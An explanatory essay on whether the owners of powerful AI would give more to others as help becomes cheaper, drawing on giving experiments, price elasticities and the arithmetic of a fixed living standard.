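# Will the controllers of powerful AI share more as helping gets cheaper?

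## What does it mean for helping to get cheaper?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do any work a person can do. If AGI also had good robot bodies, many people could lose their livelihoods because machines would do the same jobs for less money. Income would go instead to whoever owns the machines or can give them orders. A *controller* is whoever decides how to use the output of powerful AI. This is most likely a human owner, but it could be an AI system acting on its own preferences.

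What happens to everybody else would then depend a good deal on what controllers are willing to pay for. Some writers are not very worried about this, reasoning that looking after everybody would cost a controller so little that even a slight wish to help would be enough. Their argument combines simple arithmetic with a guess about how much people give when giving costs them less. Economists have a lot of evidence about that behaviour.

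### The claim about human owners

*You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (Scott Alexander, January 2026) gives a cheerful version of the claim. The post is for well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear they have only a few years to get rich before AI permanently fixes everyone's place in society. Alexander calls a future in which oligarchs capture everything a "tiny shoreline" between human extinction and limitless plenty. He says readers would be fine even there, because Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has promised to give 10% of his wealth to the less fortunate. In Alexander's "worst-case scenario", readers would each own a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

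The post is partly a joke. Alexander explained afterwards, in *Open Thread 415*, that he wanted people to think bigger than a job in business software. But the same inference also appears in a serious interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. The host, Rob Wiblin, suggests that 1% of world output, spread fairly evenly, might let everyone live in luxury, so very limited charity from the powerful could be enough. Shulman, a researcher who has worked on the economics of advanced AI, relies more on governments continuing what they already do, which is to redistribute a large part of what their countries produce. If they keep doing so at today's rates while output grows a hundredfold or a thousandfold, people end up hundreds of times richer. Shulman is much less confident about dictatorships and oligarchies. A regime that no longer needs its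 citizens as soldiers, workers or taxpayers has lost its practical reasons to treat them well, so how they fare depends heavily on what the people in charge want.

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, are more skeptical of private generosity. They rank schemes for sharing income after AGI by how much control over the machines each would give to individuals, and philanthropy comes last. But they describe one way it could last, which they call a *philanthropic equilibrium*. The owners of the robots would value one another's cooperation, and each would cooperate only with owners who make a yearly transfer to the rest of the population. An owner who skipped the payment would lose the others' cooperation, so every owner would pay. Trammell and Ho compare this to taxation, where rich people who pay their taxes fund the courts that go after rich people who don't. A shock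 to the owners' history of dealing with one another, or a new bargain among them, could end the arrangement. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

They nonetheless see no fundamental reason why large transfers to people whose labour has little market value could not continue. Essentially every developed country already makes them, above all to the elderly.

In a philanthropic equilibrium, each owner pays because the others would punish a failure to pay, so no owner has to be kind. Alexander's moon depends on an owner who wants to give without being forced. A low cost helps in both cases, because there is less to gain by skipping a small payment, but only the voluntary gift depends on how a person's generosity responds to cost.

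Today's owners may not be the controllers. *on owning galaxies*, an essay written partly in answer to Alexander, treats property rights as entries in government databases that a far more powerful AI would have no reason to respect. Alexander replied that AI may well keep following its developer's published rules, in which case money could keep its value, but defended this only as one scenario among many. Some people also argue that AI systems themselves will share more as helping gets cheaper, but the claim about human owners is easier to compare with evidence on human giving.

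### The arithmetic of a fixed floor

A *fixed floor* is a standard of living that somebody guarantees to everyone and does not raise as the world gets richer. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects 8.2 billion people for July 2026, so a floor of $10,000 per person per year would cost $82 trillion a year. World output in 2026 is about $128 trillion, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which uses October forecasts from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The floor would take 64% of that output, which is more than any plausible amount of generosity could pay for today.

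Now let output grow and leave the floor and the population where they are.

| World output per year | Cost of the $10,000 floor, as a share of output | What 1% of output would give each person |
|---|---|---|
| $128 trillion (2026) | 64% | $156 |
| A hundred times that | 0.64% | about $15,600 |
| A thousand times that | 0.064% | about $156,000 |

This is the solid part of the claim. Helping goes from being a burden no one could afford to one smaller than what many countries spend on a single government department, even if people become no more generous.

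These figures depend on the assumptions. Market exchange rates understate what people in poor countries can buy with their money. The IMF's April *Statistical Appendix* (2026) also values output at purchasing power parity, which corrects for price differences between countries, and puts world output in 2026 at $222.8 trillion. The floor then costs 37% of output today and 0.37% after a hundredfold rise in output. Population growth has a smaller effect. If population reaches the peak of 10.6 billion that the Census Bureau projects for 2092, the share at market exchange rates after a hundredfold rise goes from 0.64% to 0.83%.

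Wiblin's 1% is a little optimistic for a hundredfold rise, because 1% of world output would then equal today's world output. Shared equally, that is $15,600 each, which is comfortable by world standards but not luxurious by American ones. Output per person in the United States is around $93,000, based on the Voronoi figure for its economy and the population of 350 million in JIRCAS's *The Changing Global Population Landscape* (2026). The world economy would have to grow to about 600 times its current size for 1% of its output to give everyone that much.

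Growth on this scale is a big assumption. At the 3.1% annual rate the IMF projects for 2026, a hundredfold rise would take about 150 years. Shulman has in mind an economy of self-copying machines that doubles at least once a year. At one doubling a year, the same rise would take less than seven years.

The result depends more on two further assumptions than on any of these figures. The first is that the floor stays fixed. If people come to judge a decent life by what those around them have, and controllers accept that standard, the cost might not shrink at all as a share of income. A floor set at half of average income costs half of all income, however rich the world gets. The second assumption is about who pays. The table gives the cost as a share of world output, but Alexander's moon comes out of one person's pledge. After a hundredfold rise in output, a single owner would have to receive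 6.4% of everything the world produces for 10% of their income to cover the $10,000 floor.

### Price, outlay and elasticity

So much for what help would cost. To connect cost with behaviour, economists use a few terms that are easy to mix up.

The *price of giving* is what it costs the giver for the recipient to get one more dollar, or one more unit of help. When someone hands a dollar to a stranger, the price is one dollar. A *match* lowers the price by adding to the gift. If an employer adds a dollar to every dollar its staff donate, the charity gets two dollars for each dollar an employee gives, so the price is 50 cents. A *rebate* lowers the price by giving the donor part of the money back. Someone who pays tax at 40% and can deduct a gift from taxable income gets back 40 cents on each dollar, so the price is 60 cents.

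Once a third party is involved, every gift has two sizes. The *amount received* is what reaches the recipient, including any match or subsidy. The *outlay* is what the giver is finally out of pocket. The two are connected by a simple rule:

outlay = price of giving × amount received

The *price elasticity of giving* is the percentage change in giving for each one per cent change in its price. It is normally negative, since people tend to give more when giving gets cheaper. "Giving" can mean either what the recipient receives or what the giver spends, and an elasticity is hard to interpret without knowing which.

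Suppose a donor gives a food bank $100 a year, and then someone starts matching donations dollar for dollar. The donor's price for getting a dollar to the food bank falls from a dollar to 50 cents. If the donor still gives $100, the food bank now gets $200.

The elasticity of outlay is zero, because the donor still spent $100. The elasticity of the amount received depends on how changes are measured. In simple percentages from the starting point, the amount received rose by 100% while the price fell by 50%, so the elasticity is 100 divided by −50, or −2. Economists more often use logarithms, which treat a doubling and a halving as changes of equal size in opposite directions. The natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.69 and that of one half is about −0.69, so the elasticity is −1.

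Simple percentages also give a different elasticity when the change is reversed. Suppose the match ends, the price goes back up to a dollar and the amount received drops back to $100. The amount received has fallen 50% for a 100% rise in price, an elasticity of −0.5, although the donor has paid $100 throughout. Logarithms give −1 in both directions. For large changes, simple percentages are close to useless. If the price fell a thousandfold and the donor still paid $100, they would give an elasticity of −1,000, while logarithms would still give −1.

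In logarithms, then, −1 for the amount received is the dividing line. It marks a giver who spends the same whatever the price. The elasticity for outlay is always the elasticity for the amount received plus one. Here is what the donor would do at three different elasticities when the price halves:

| Elasticity of the amount received (logarithms) | Amount received, from $100 | Outlay, from $100 |
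|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | $141 | $71 |
| −1 | $200 | $100 |
| −1.5 | $283 | $141 |

The food bank receives more in every row, even the top one, where the donor responds to the match by spending less. A reader who took a reported −1 for a simple percentage would wrongly expect the food bank to receive $150 and the donor to save $25.

### Richer owners and cheaper help

The discussion so far has held the donor's wealth constant, but powerful AI would make its controllers enormously richer and might also make help cheaper. These are separate causes of giving. The *price effect* is the change in giving caused by help becoming cheaper relative to other purchases, and the *income effect* is the change caused by the donor becoming richer.

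Suppose that feeding one person for a year costs $1,000, and so does a block of computing power that the owner wants. Feeding one person then means giving up one block. Now AI cuts both costs to $100. The same money buys ten times as much computing or feeds ten times as many people, but feeding one person still means giving up one block. The owner has become richer, but help has not become cheaper compared with anything else the owner might buy, so any extra giving that follows is an income effect.

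Helping becomes relatively cheaper only if the price of what recipients need falls faster than the price of what owners want. If food falls to $10 and a block of computing only to $100, feeding a person costs the owner a tenth of a block. If food instead falls to $100 and a block of computing to $10, feeding a person costs ten blocks, so helping has become more expensive measured in computing, even though the food bill has fallen by 90%.

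In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin explains the Baumol effect. Goods whose production improves fastest become cheap, as food has since 1800, and goods whose production improves slowly, such as health care and education, become relatively expensive. Shulman thinks AI would improve production in those slow sectors too. Software as efficient as a human brain would run on 20 watts, less than a cent's worth of electricity an hour, and could provide medical advice or individual teaching around the clock. Much of what poor people lack would then cost very little.

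Some things owners want cannot become plentiful. In an earlier essay, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander expects anything in fixed supply, such as land on Earth or authentic works of art, to rise sharply in value. Shulman likewise expects many old capital goods to lose value relative to natural resources. Rank is also scarce, since only one person can be the richest. An owner who mostly wants such things would find food and medicine cheap by comparison. But people also need somewhere to live, and if helping them means giving up land, helping becomes more expensive as land does.

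Computing power is the hard case because it may get very cheap without an owner ever having enough of it. By Shulman's figures, capturing 5% or 10% of the sunlight that reaches Earth would supply about a million watts per person, against a few thousand today. Keeping everybody at today's level of energy use would therefore take well under 1% of the total. But each watt that heats someone's house is still a watt that can't run a computer. If machines needed only 20 watts to do the work of a human brain, the 2,000 watts that keep one person comfortable could instead run machines doing the work of a hundred people. An owner with modest ambitions would hardly notice the loss, but one who wants as much computing as possible would be making a real sacrifice for every person helped.

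In Alexander's moon example, only income changes. A moon is the same kind of thing that the owner of a galaxy already holds, so giving one away still means giving up exactly one moon, which the owner can spare because of all the others. The fixed-floor table also reflects only income, since its shares would be the same whether or not help had become cheaper relative to anything else. Studies of matches and tax deductions mostly measure how people respond to the price of giving, because that is mainly what a match or deduction changes. A strong response to price does not guarantee that people will give much more as they grow rich.

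### Three meanings of "sharing more"

Suppose an owner has $1 million and gives away $10,000 when it costs one dollar to get a dollar's worth of help to someone. Some years later, the owner has $100 million, the same help costs 10 cents, and the owner gives away $100,000. Is the owner sharing more?

Recipients get $1 million worth of help instead of $10,000, a hundred times as much, while the giver spends only ten times as much. But the giver now spends 0.1% of their fortune instead of 1%, so by that measure they have become a tenth as generous.

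All three are reasonable meanings of sharing more, and people switch between them. For someone who needs a meal or a doctor, the amount received matters most, and it can rise while outlay shrinks, as it did for the food bank at an elasticity of −0.5. Outlay shows whether a lower price leads givers to spend more or only lets the same money buy more help. The share of wealth given away matters most to anyone who cares about how much of the future other people will own, because a floor that costs 0.64% of output leaves more than 99% in the controllers' hands. The same evidence can show a rise in one measure and a fall in another. A matching scheme may get more food to the hungry while its donors spend less than before, and a billionaire's donations may grow every year while shrinking as a share of their wealth.

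## Why do people give, and what does each motive predict when the price falls?

When helping gets cheaper, a donor can help more people, keep the saving, or do a bit of both. Their choice depends on what they want from giving. Someone who pays for a nephew's piano lessons wants him to learn, and will happily spend less if the teacher lowers the fee. Someone who puts $20 in the collection plate every Sunday will probably keep giving $20, even if the church can do more with it.

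### Andreoni's model of giving

In the simplest economic theory of charity, known as *pure altruism*, donors want other people to be better off and don't care who pays for it. A pure altruist is therefore content to let somebody else give. Andreoni and Payne (2013) point out in *Charitable Giving* that if everyone were like that, only a tiny fraction of the population would donate. The theory fits the facts badly, since most American households give something every year, and their gifts come to nearly 2% of income.

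Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, adds a second reason to give, developing an idea from a paper of the year before. A giver's satisfaction, U, depends on three things:

U = u(x, G, g)

Here x is what the giver has left to spend on themselves, G is the total help recipients get from everyone, and g is this giver's own gift. A dollar given raises both G and g, and the enjoyment the giver gets from g itself is called *warm glow*. The formula describes a pure altruist if we drop g, and someone for whom donating is like buying any other treat if we drop G. A giver who cares about both is an *impure altruist*.

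The name "warm glow" was meant to be slightly rude. Andreoni and Payne explain that it is a black box, which could contain sympathy, guilt, a wish for approval or obedience to custom. The formula also needs to specify whether the glow comes from the amount the donor spends or the amount the recipient gets, because g could mean either once the price falls below a dollar.

### What a lower price does to each giver

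Suppose a giver has $100, a recipient has nothing, and the giver spends $50 on the recipient at full price. What happens when help gets cheaper?

When the price of helping falls, a pure altruist has a reason to buy more help, because each dollar does more good. Total spending may rise or fall at first. But the recipient's needs are limited, and once they are met, any further fall in the price only reduces what the altruist spends.

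If the warm glow comes from spending, the giver cares only about how much money they keep and how much they give, not what the gift buys. They therefore still give $50 when the price falls, and the amount received rises in inverse proportion to the price, so its price elasticity is −1.

If the glow comes from results, the effect of a lower price depends largely on whether the giver is easily satisfied. If the price of a dinner halves, someone who wants to have provided one good dinner will provide the same dinner and spend half as much, but someone whose glow keeps growing with every dinner will behave more like an altruist who counts only their own good deeds.

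Some givers want everyone to end up with the same amount. Suppose the giver starts with $100, the recipient starts with nothing, and each dollar the recipient gets costs the giver p dollars. If the giver spends x dollars, the giver keeps 100 − x and the recipient gets x/p. These are equal when x = 100 × p/(1 + p), which shrinks towards zero as help gets cheaper.

| What the giver wants | Price $1 | Price 50 cents | Price 1 cent |
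|---|---|---|---|
| The recipient's needs met, up to $200 | spends $50, recipient gets $50 | spends $60, recipient gets $120 | spends $2, recipient gets $200 |
| To have spent $50 on giving | spends $50, recipient gets $50 | spends $50, recipient gets $100 | spends $50, recipient gets $5,000 |
| To have provided $50 of help | spends $50, recipient gets $50 | spends $25, recipient gets $50 | spends 50 cents, recipient gets $50 |
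| Equal outcomes | spends $50, recipient gets $50 | spends $33, recipient gets $67 | spends 99 cents, recipient gets $99 |

The altruist's $60 and $200 are made up for illustration, and the other rows follow from each giver's motive. When help is very cheap, the recipient gets the most from the giver who cares only about how much they spend, even though that giver has no interest in whether the recipient needs $5,000.

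Equality looks cheap in this table only because there is one recipient. With a million recipients who all start from nothing, the giver has to give each of them as much as the giver keeps. Even when a dollar of help costs a tenth of a cent, that takes 99.9% of the giver's fortune. An owner who wanted to be no richer than anyone else would therefore give away nearly everything even at very low prices.

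### Gifts that change nothing

To find out whether warm glow exists, it helps to look at gifts that do no good. Crumpler and Grossman, in *An Experimental Test of Warm Glow Giving*, had 144 students at a Minnesota university each choose a charity from a list of ten. The experimenters promised the charity $10. Each student then got $10 of their own and could pass on as much of it as they liked, but for every dollar a student gave, the experimenters gave a dollar less. The charity would get $10 whatever happened. (In one of the six sessions the sums were $15.)

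In this experiment, no gift could increase the amount the charity received, so a pure altruist would have kept the money. But among the 102 students who showed in a later test that they understood the rules, 57% gave something, and the average gift was about a fifth of the money.

Crumpler and Grossman note that some givers may have wanted to save the experimenters money, or thought the experimenters hoped to see them give. In later sessions, they added a quiz just before the decision to make clear that gifts would not change how much the charity received. The share of people who gave was 77% in the sessions without the quiz and 51% in the sessions with it, so understanding the rules clearly probably does discourage some people from giving. In similar experiments where gifts did reach the charity, people gave between 30% and 50% of their money. On that rough comparison, warm glow could account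 for about half of what people give in a laboratory.

Andreoni and Payne describe a version by Tonin and Vlassopoulos that used work in place of money. The experimenters told people that a charity would get £15 whatever they did, but that the harder they worked, the more of the £15 would count as their own contribution, and people worked harder. In another study, Harbaugh, Mayr and Burghart measured people's brain activity while part of their $100 payment went to charity. The signs of pleasure were stronger when people chose to donate than when the experimenters took the same sum. But people also preferred larger compulsory donations to smaller ones. They can't have been enjoying their own generosity in that case, so they must have cared about the charity as well.

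### Money spent or good done?

Whether an owner enjoys spending or enjoys results matters a great deal to anyone hoping to live off that owner's generosity. Null's *Warm Glow, Information, and Inefficient Charitable Giving* tested this on 205 members of Kiwanis, Lions and Rotary clubs in California who already gave to charity. Each divided $100 of research money between their club and three development charities with similar missions: CARE, Mercy Corps and Oxfam. At each session, one decision was picked at random and carried out.

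At first, all three charities got a dollar-for-dollar match, and most people split their gift among them. Null then changed the matches to 50 cents, $1 and $1.50 per dollar given, so getting a dollar to a charity cost 67, 50 or 40 cents. Anyone who cared only about the total amount received, and saw the charities as interchangeable, should have moved everything to the cheapest. Only 14 people did. Another 62 moved part of their gift, 44 changed nothing and 23 moved money toward a charity with a smaller match. Those who responded at all passed up matching money equal to almost a quarter of what they gave.

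Null attributes about two thirds of this splitting to warm glow, since giving to three charities feels better than giving to one, and the rest to fear of choosing the wrong charity. Some of the 44 may have been confused or not trying very hard, but the responses to a last question are harder to dismiss that way. One charity would get a match of $3 for every dollar given and the others $1.50, and people could spend $5 of their gift to find out which charity had the higher match. Someone giving $100 could get $380 to that charity by paying, or an average of $300 to a charity by guessing. Only 40% of people paid.

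These people were dividing someone else's money, so the experiment shows how they chose between charities, not whether they would give up more of their own when helping gets cheaper. Work is a better test of that. In *Working for the “warm glow”*, Imas (2014) had people do a task that earned money either for themselves or for a charity. When the sums were small, people worked harder for the charity. When the sums were larger, people working for themselves put in more effort, but people working for charity did not. Larger sums lower the price of helping, since the same effort earns the charity more. People working for charity still put in the same effort, as we would expect if they wanted to feel they had done their part.

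Steward, Macis and colleagues (2026), in *Incentives and prosocial discomfort*, found that people responded more to results. They offered 31 people uncomfortable electric shocks in exchange for donations of up to $20 to a charity each person had chosen, and people accepted more often as the donation grew. But participants could only accept or refuse each offer. They couldn't accept a larger donation and ask for a milder shock, which is the option that matters if a giver wants only results.

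People do take that option when someone offers it. Lewis and Small, in *Ineffective Altruism*, asked 780 people to imagine a fundraiser collecting for mosquito nets at a railway station. When a net cost $8 they said they would give $5.48 on average, and when it cost $3 they said $4.13. About a third named the exact price of one net. They wanted to have provided a net, and could do so for less when nets were cheaper. Average giving fell by a quarter but would still buy twice as many nets at the lower price, so the amount received had an elasticity of about −0.7.

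With real money the effect nearly vanished. Lewis and Small gave 587 people 30 cents at a time to share with a food bank. When told the cost of a meal, people gave 10.5 cents if it was 5 cents and 11 cents if it was 10. When told instead how many meals a dollar would buy, they gave slightly more when meals were cheaper. The stakes were tiny, but halving the price barely changed how much people gave under either wording.

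*Impure Impact Giving* (Hungerman and Ottoni-Wilhelm, 2018) has the best evidence from larger gifts, drawn from twelve years of donations to a university in Indiana. For 19 months, one graduate of the class of 1960 matched classmates' gifts dollar for dollar. Throughout the twelve years, Indiana gave its residents a tax credit worth half of what they donated, up to a limit. Both schemes cut the price of giving the university a dollar to 50 cents. If donors cared only about how much the university received, the two should have worked equally well.

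Donors responded much more to the match than to the tax credit. The price elasticity of the amount the university received was about −1.2 for the match and only about −0.2 for the tax credit. When the match halved the price, donors gave a little over a tenth more of their own money. At an elasticity of −0.2, a tax credit that halves the price would get the university about 15% more, while donors would spend over 40% less of their own money.

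Hungerman and Ottoni-Wilhelm explain the gap by combining two kinds of satisfaction, one from results and one from the size of the cheque. A match makes results cheaper, but it still costs a dollar to feel that you have given a dollar. A tax credit makes both cheaper. In their simplest example, the elasticity under a match is

−1 + (1 − γ)(1 + e)

where γ is the weight of warm glow, from 0 to 1, and e is the elasticity under a tax credit. If γ is 1, the donor cares only about the cheque, e drops out and the answer is −1. If γ is 0, the donor cares only about results and the two elasticities are equal. The simple formula can't produce the Indiana numbers, though. With e at −0.2 it gives values between −0.2 and −1, and never −1.2. The full model can, because in it donors with a warm glow are also less inclined to cut back when somebody else's money arrives.

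Powerful AI would lower the price of giving more like a match than a refund. If robots make food cheaper, each dollar an owner gives will feed more people, and the owner won't get any money back. Although there is no matching donor to set an example, the match results are still the better guide. They suggest that as help gets cheaper, owners will spend about the same amount on giving and recipients will get much more for it.

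### Being watched and being asked

People also give to look good. A gift is good evidence of generosity if a selfish person wouldn't have made it, so it must cost the giver something. An owner who feeds a city for the price of a sandwich shows very little generosity. *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2005) develops a theory about a similar problem, which is that onlookers can't tell why people did a good deed if they were rewarded for it. Ariely, Bracha and Meier found this kind of effect in *Doing Good or Doing Well?* (2009), an experiment in which people earned donations for charity by tapping keys. Paying people personally as well made them work harder in private but had little effect on those working in public.

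An owner who refuses to feed a city when it would cost no more than a sandwich looks dreadful. Reputation could therefore push nearly every owner who is being watched to do the minimum, without giving any of them much reason to do more.

People who give partly to look good can respond to a fall in price by giving less, because a smaller gift can still make them look good. In *Give less but give smart*, Butera and Horn (2020) gave people in a laboratory information about how good different charities were. Giving to a better charity is in effect cheaper, because each dollar does more good. When people received this information privately, they gave more to better charities. But when everyone could see it, 34% of donors, those who cared more about recognition, gave less to better charities and relied on the charity's quality to make up for the smaller gift.

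People also give because of social pressure, to avoid saying no to someone's face. DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, sent fundraisers door to door and warned some households beforehand with a flyer. Fewer of those households opened the door. When the flyer included a box to tick for no visit, donations also dropped, mostly small ones. Someone who gives ten dollars to get a stranger off the doorstep isn't thinking about how many meals it buys, so the price of giving should hardly affect them, while being asked affects them a lot. Andreoni and Payne note that people rarely give to charity without an explicit request, whether from a friend, a telephone campaign or a television appeal.

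### Nobody watching, nobody asking

An owner of powerful AI could look after millions of people with a single instruction to the machines, at a cost too small to notice. If nobody saw or asked, neither social pressure nor concern for reputation would give the owner a reason to help.

The warm glow from spending might survive a fall in price. Crumpler and Grossman's students gave anonymously, but they were holding a form that asked how much they wished to give. The other laboratory experiments also presented people with the opportunity, so none of these experiments shows that people would think of giving if the subject never came up. The glow may also require a real sacrifice. Evren and Minardi (2011) model warm glow as a liking for the freedom to be selfish, in which a person values having had the selfish option even while planning not to take it. If that option is worth only a few cents,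 turning it down may not feel especially good. And an owner who does get a glow from spending can get it from funding an opera house. Null's donors meant well and still passed up a lot of money for charity.

Warm glow from results can also motivate people to give without an audience, but they may soon have enough of it and stop. A third of the people in the mosquito net study stopped at one net. An owner with the same habit might save one town, feel very good about it, and not help the next one, even though helping would cost almost nothing.

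The remaining owners care how other people's lives go. Those who want equality would have to give up most of what they own, but pure altruists would not, so pure altruists best fit the hope that slight generosity will be enough. An owner who cares even slightly whether strangers eat would find feeding them worthwhile at some price, and machines may eventually bring the cost below that price. An owner who gives only to be thanked may have no such price.

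## How do people divide money in the laboratory when the price of giving changes?

We can't predict from theory alone how an owner will respond to cheaper help, because that depends on what the owner wants. Economists try to measure how people respond by giving them money and varying what it costs to pass some of it on.

Researchers usually start from the *dictator game*. An experimenter gives one person some money and asks how much of it should go to an anonymous stranger, who has no say. On average, people give away about a fifth. In the ordinary game, giving the stranger a dollar always costs the giver a dollar, so it measures generosity only at that price.

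### Tokens worth different amounts

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, varied the price of giving with tokens worth more to one person than to the other. One of their 176 students might get 60 tokens, worth 10 cents each if kept and 20 cents if passed to another student. Giving the other student a dollar then cost 50 cents. Everyone made eight of these decisions, at prices from 33 cents to $3. The 34 students in the last session made three more, including prices of 25 cents and $4. The experimenters picked one decision per student at random and paid it out.

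The share of tokens that students passed on is also their outlay, as a share of what they could have kept.

| Price of getting a dollar to the other student | Average outlay, all 176 students | Average outlay on the three extra decisions, 34 students |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | | 8.5% |
| $3 | 20% | |
| $2 | 21% | |
| $1 | 23–24% | 17% |
| 50 cents | 30–32% | |
| 33 cents | 32% | |
| 25 cents | | 37% |

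As the price of getting a dollar to the recipient fell from $3 to 33 cents, average outlay rose from 20% to 32% of the sum being divided. That is an elasticity of about −0.2 for outlay and −1.2 for the amount received. Hungerman and Ottoni-Wilhelm found the same elasticities for matched gifts to the university in Indiana. Most of the rise came as the price fell from a dollar to 50 cents, and almost none from there to 33 cents. The smaller group responded more strongly. Their outlay more than doubled as the price fell from $1 to 25 cents, an elasticity of about −0.6.

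Numbers like these mean little unless people have fairly stable preferences. If someone picks one split over another, and later picks the second when they could have had the first with money to spare, no fixed set of preferences can explain both choices. The generalized axiom of revealed preference, the GARP of the title, rules out such contradictions, including those that appear only when several choices are combined. Eighteen students broke it, fifteen of them only slightly. When Andreoni and Miller simulated people who chose at random on the eight main decisions, 78% broke it.

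The students mostly had clear preferences, but their preferences differed. Forty of them (23%) kept everything at every price. Another 25 (14%) always left both people with the same amount. Eleven (6%) made the total as large as possible, giving everything away when the price was below a dollar and keeping everything when it was above. The remaining 100 followed these patterns less strictly. Andreoni and Miller grouped each of them with the nearest type, which brought the totals to 47% of all students as selfish, 30% as equalising and 22% as total-maximising.

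These types respond differently to the price of giving. A strict equaliser with 40 tokens must pass on 30 of them to leave both students with the same amount when the price is $3, but only 10 when the price is 33 cents. The 25 strict equalisers therefore supplied more than half of all the tokens given at $3, but only about a ninth at 33 cents. The eleven strict total-maximisers gave nothing at $3 and supplied about a fifth of the tokens given at 33 cents. As helping gets cheaper, a society may have to rely less on its egalitarians and more on other people.

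A few students gave up money to keep the other person poorer. In the last session, Andreoni and Miller fixed how many tokens each person would get and let the student choose what a token was worth, from nothing to 10 cents. With 10 tokens for the student and 130 for the stranger, choosing 10 cents gave them $1 and $13. Eight of the 34 students chose less than 10 cents at least once, mostly when the stranger stood to get more than they did, a position that an owner of powerful AI would seldom be in.

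### A formula for the choices

Economists often summarise these choices with one formula. It describes a giver who chooses s and o to make U as large as possible:

U = [a s^r + (1 − a) o^r]^(1/r), where s + p o = m

Here s is what the giver keeps, o is what the other person receives, p is the price of giving, and m is what the giver has if they give nothing. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight the giver puts on their own money, so at one half they care about both people equally. The number r, at most 1, describes how much they mind a lopsided split, from hardly at all when r is close to 1 to very much when r is a large negative number.

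At the giver's best split, the last dollar must bring as much satisfaction if they keep it as if they give it away. Another dollar kept adds satisfaction in proportion to a s^(r−1). A dollar spent on giving gets the other person 1/p dollars, so it adds satisfaction in proportion to (1 − a) o^(r−1)/p. Setting these equal and rearranging gives

(o/s)^(1−r) = (1 − a)/(a p)

If we write k for (1 − a)/a and e for 1/(1 − r), this becomes

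o/s = (k/p)^e

Here k is the weight the giver puts on the other person relative to themselves, and e is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how readily the giver shifts spending between self and others when the price of giving changes. If the price falls by 1%, the other person's money rises by about e% relative to the giver's.

Outlay is p times o, so the ratio of outlay to what the giver keeps is k^e × p^(1−e). When e is exactly 1, the price drops out and the giver spends the same whatever help costs. When e is above 1, outlay rises as help gets cheaper. When e is below 1, it shrinks. Here are three givers who each have $100 and give $20 of it at full price:

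| Elasticity of substitution | Price $1 | Price 50 cents | Price 25 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 2 | spends $20, recipient gets $20 | spends $33, recipient gets $67 | spends $50, recipient gets $200 |
| e = 1 | spends $20, recipient gets $20 | spends $20, recipient gets $40 | spends $20, recipient gets $80 |
| e = 0.5 | spends $20, recipient gets $20 | spends $15, recipient gets $30 | spends $11, recipient gets $44 |

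For someone who gives away a small share of their money, the price elasticity of the amount received is close to −e. The strict types are extreme cases. A selfish student has a = 1, an equaliser has e = 0, and a total-maximiser has equal weights and an infinite e.

The total, m, matters a great deal here, but it does not appear in the ratio o/s. Under the formula, a giver who becomes a thousand times richer therefore gives away the same share. Economists assume this, and laboratory experiments barely test it. At a price of a dollar, Andreoni and Miller's students gave away 24% of $6 and 23% of $10, which supports the assumption only for totals up to $10.

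The same formula is standard in studies of ordinary shopping. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) applies it to dividing money with another person and to buying two types of food.

### Whose outlay rises?

Eight choices are too few to estimate a formula for each person, so Andreoni and Miller grouped the students who didn't fit a type exactly by the type they came closest to. The elasticity of substitution was about 2.6 for the mostly selfish, 3.0 for the mostly total-maximising and 0.74 for the mostly equalising. So even the mostly selfish students spent more on giving when it got cheaper.

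*Individual Preferences for Giving* (Fisman, Kariv and Markovits, 2005; final version 2007) reports 50 choices from each of 76 Berkeley students. For each choice, a computer screen showed the possible splits as a line, with a new slope and position each time, and students clicked on the point they preferred. Because so many of the lines crossed, it was hard for students to avoid contradicting their own earlier choices. Only eight students had no contradictions, and all eight kept everything. But for 54 of the 76, shrinking the budgets by less than a tenth would have removed every contradiction, while simulated random choosers needed a cut of 40% on average.

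Twenty students were perfectly selfish, only two always maximised the total payoff, and two came close to perfectly equalising payoffs. Most of the others fell in between. The clear-cut types in the earlier experiment may be partly due to the small number of prices it tested.

Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv (2016), in *Distributional Preferences and Political Behavior*, then put the same task online for 1,002 adults from a broad panel of Americans. The recipients were other members of the panel who took no part in the experiment. Grouping the people in all three experiments by what happens to their outlay as the price falls gives this:

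| Experiment | Outlay rises (e above 1) | Outlay stays about the same | Outlay shrinks (e below 1) | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreoni and Miller, 176 students | 47% | | 30% | 23%, who gave nothing |
| Fisman and colleagues, 76 Berkeley students | 32% | 7% | 21% | 41%, who gave almost nothing or were too inconsistent |
| Fisman and colleagues, 1,002 Americans | 42% | | 58% | |

Most students who give at all spend more on giving as it gets cheaper, but most Americans in general spend less. Many people in the last row, though, are close to the point where spending doesn't change with the price. The median r was about −0.18, which makes e about 0.84. If the price halved, a person with these values would spend at most a tenth less, and the recipient would get at least three quarters more.

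That broad sample was also less selfish than the students. Only 8% kept, on average, more than 95% of the money, and 31% put roughly equal weight on themselves and a stranger.

### Elite students and self-made money

The people who come to control powerful AI are unlikely to be average Americans. In *The Distributional Preferences of an Elite* (2015), Fisman, Jakiela, Kariv and Markovits gave the task to 208 students at Yale Law School, many of whom will end up in powerful jobs. A dollar the student gave up could bring the other person anything from 10 cents to $10, according to Boston University's *Why Money Flows Uphill*. More than 30% of the law students kept nearly everything in every decision, about twice the share in a broad sample of Americans. Yale Daily News' *Are the elite fundamentally different from other Americans* reports that 79.8% of the law students cared more about the total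 than about equality, compared with 49.8% of the broad sample.

Fisman presented this as bad news for the poor, because taxing the rich to help them usually wastes some money, and people who care about the total dislike waste. But when help is cheap, caring about the total is a reason to give more, as when a dollar from an owner brings someone else $10 worth of food. People who respond this way have e above 1 in the formula. On these results, an elite would contain more people who give nothing, but its other members would increase their spending more as help got cheaper.

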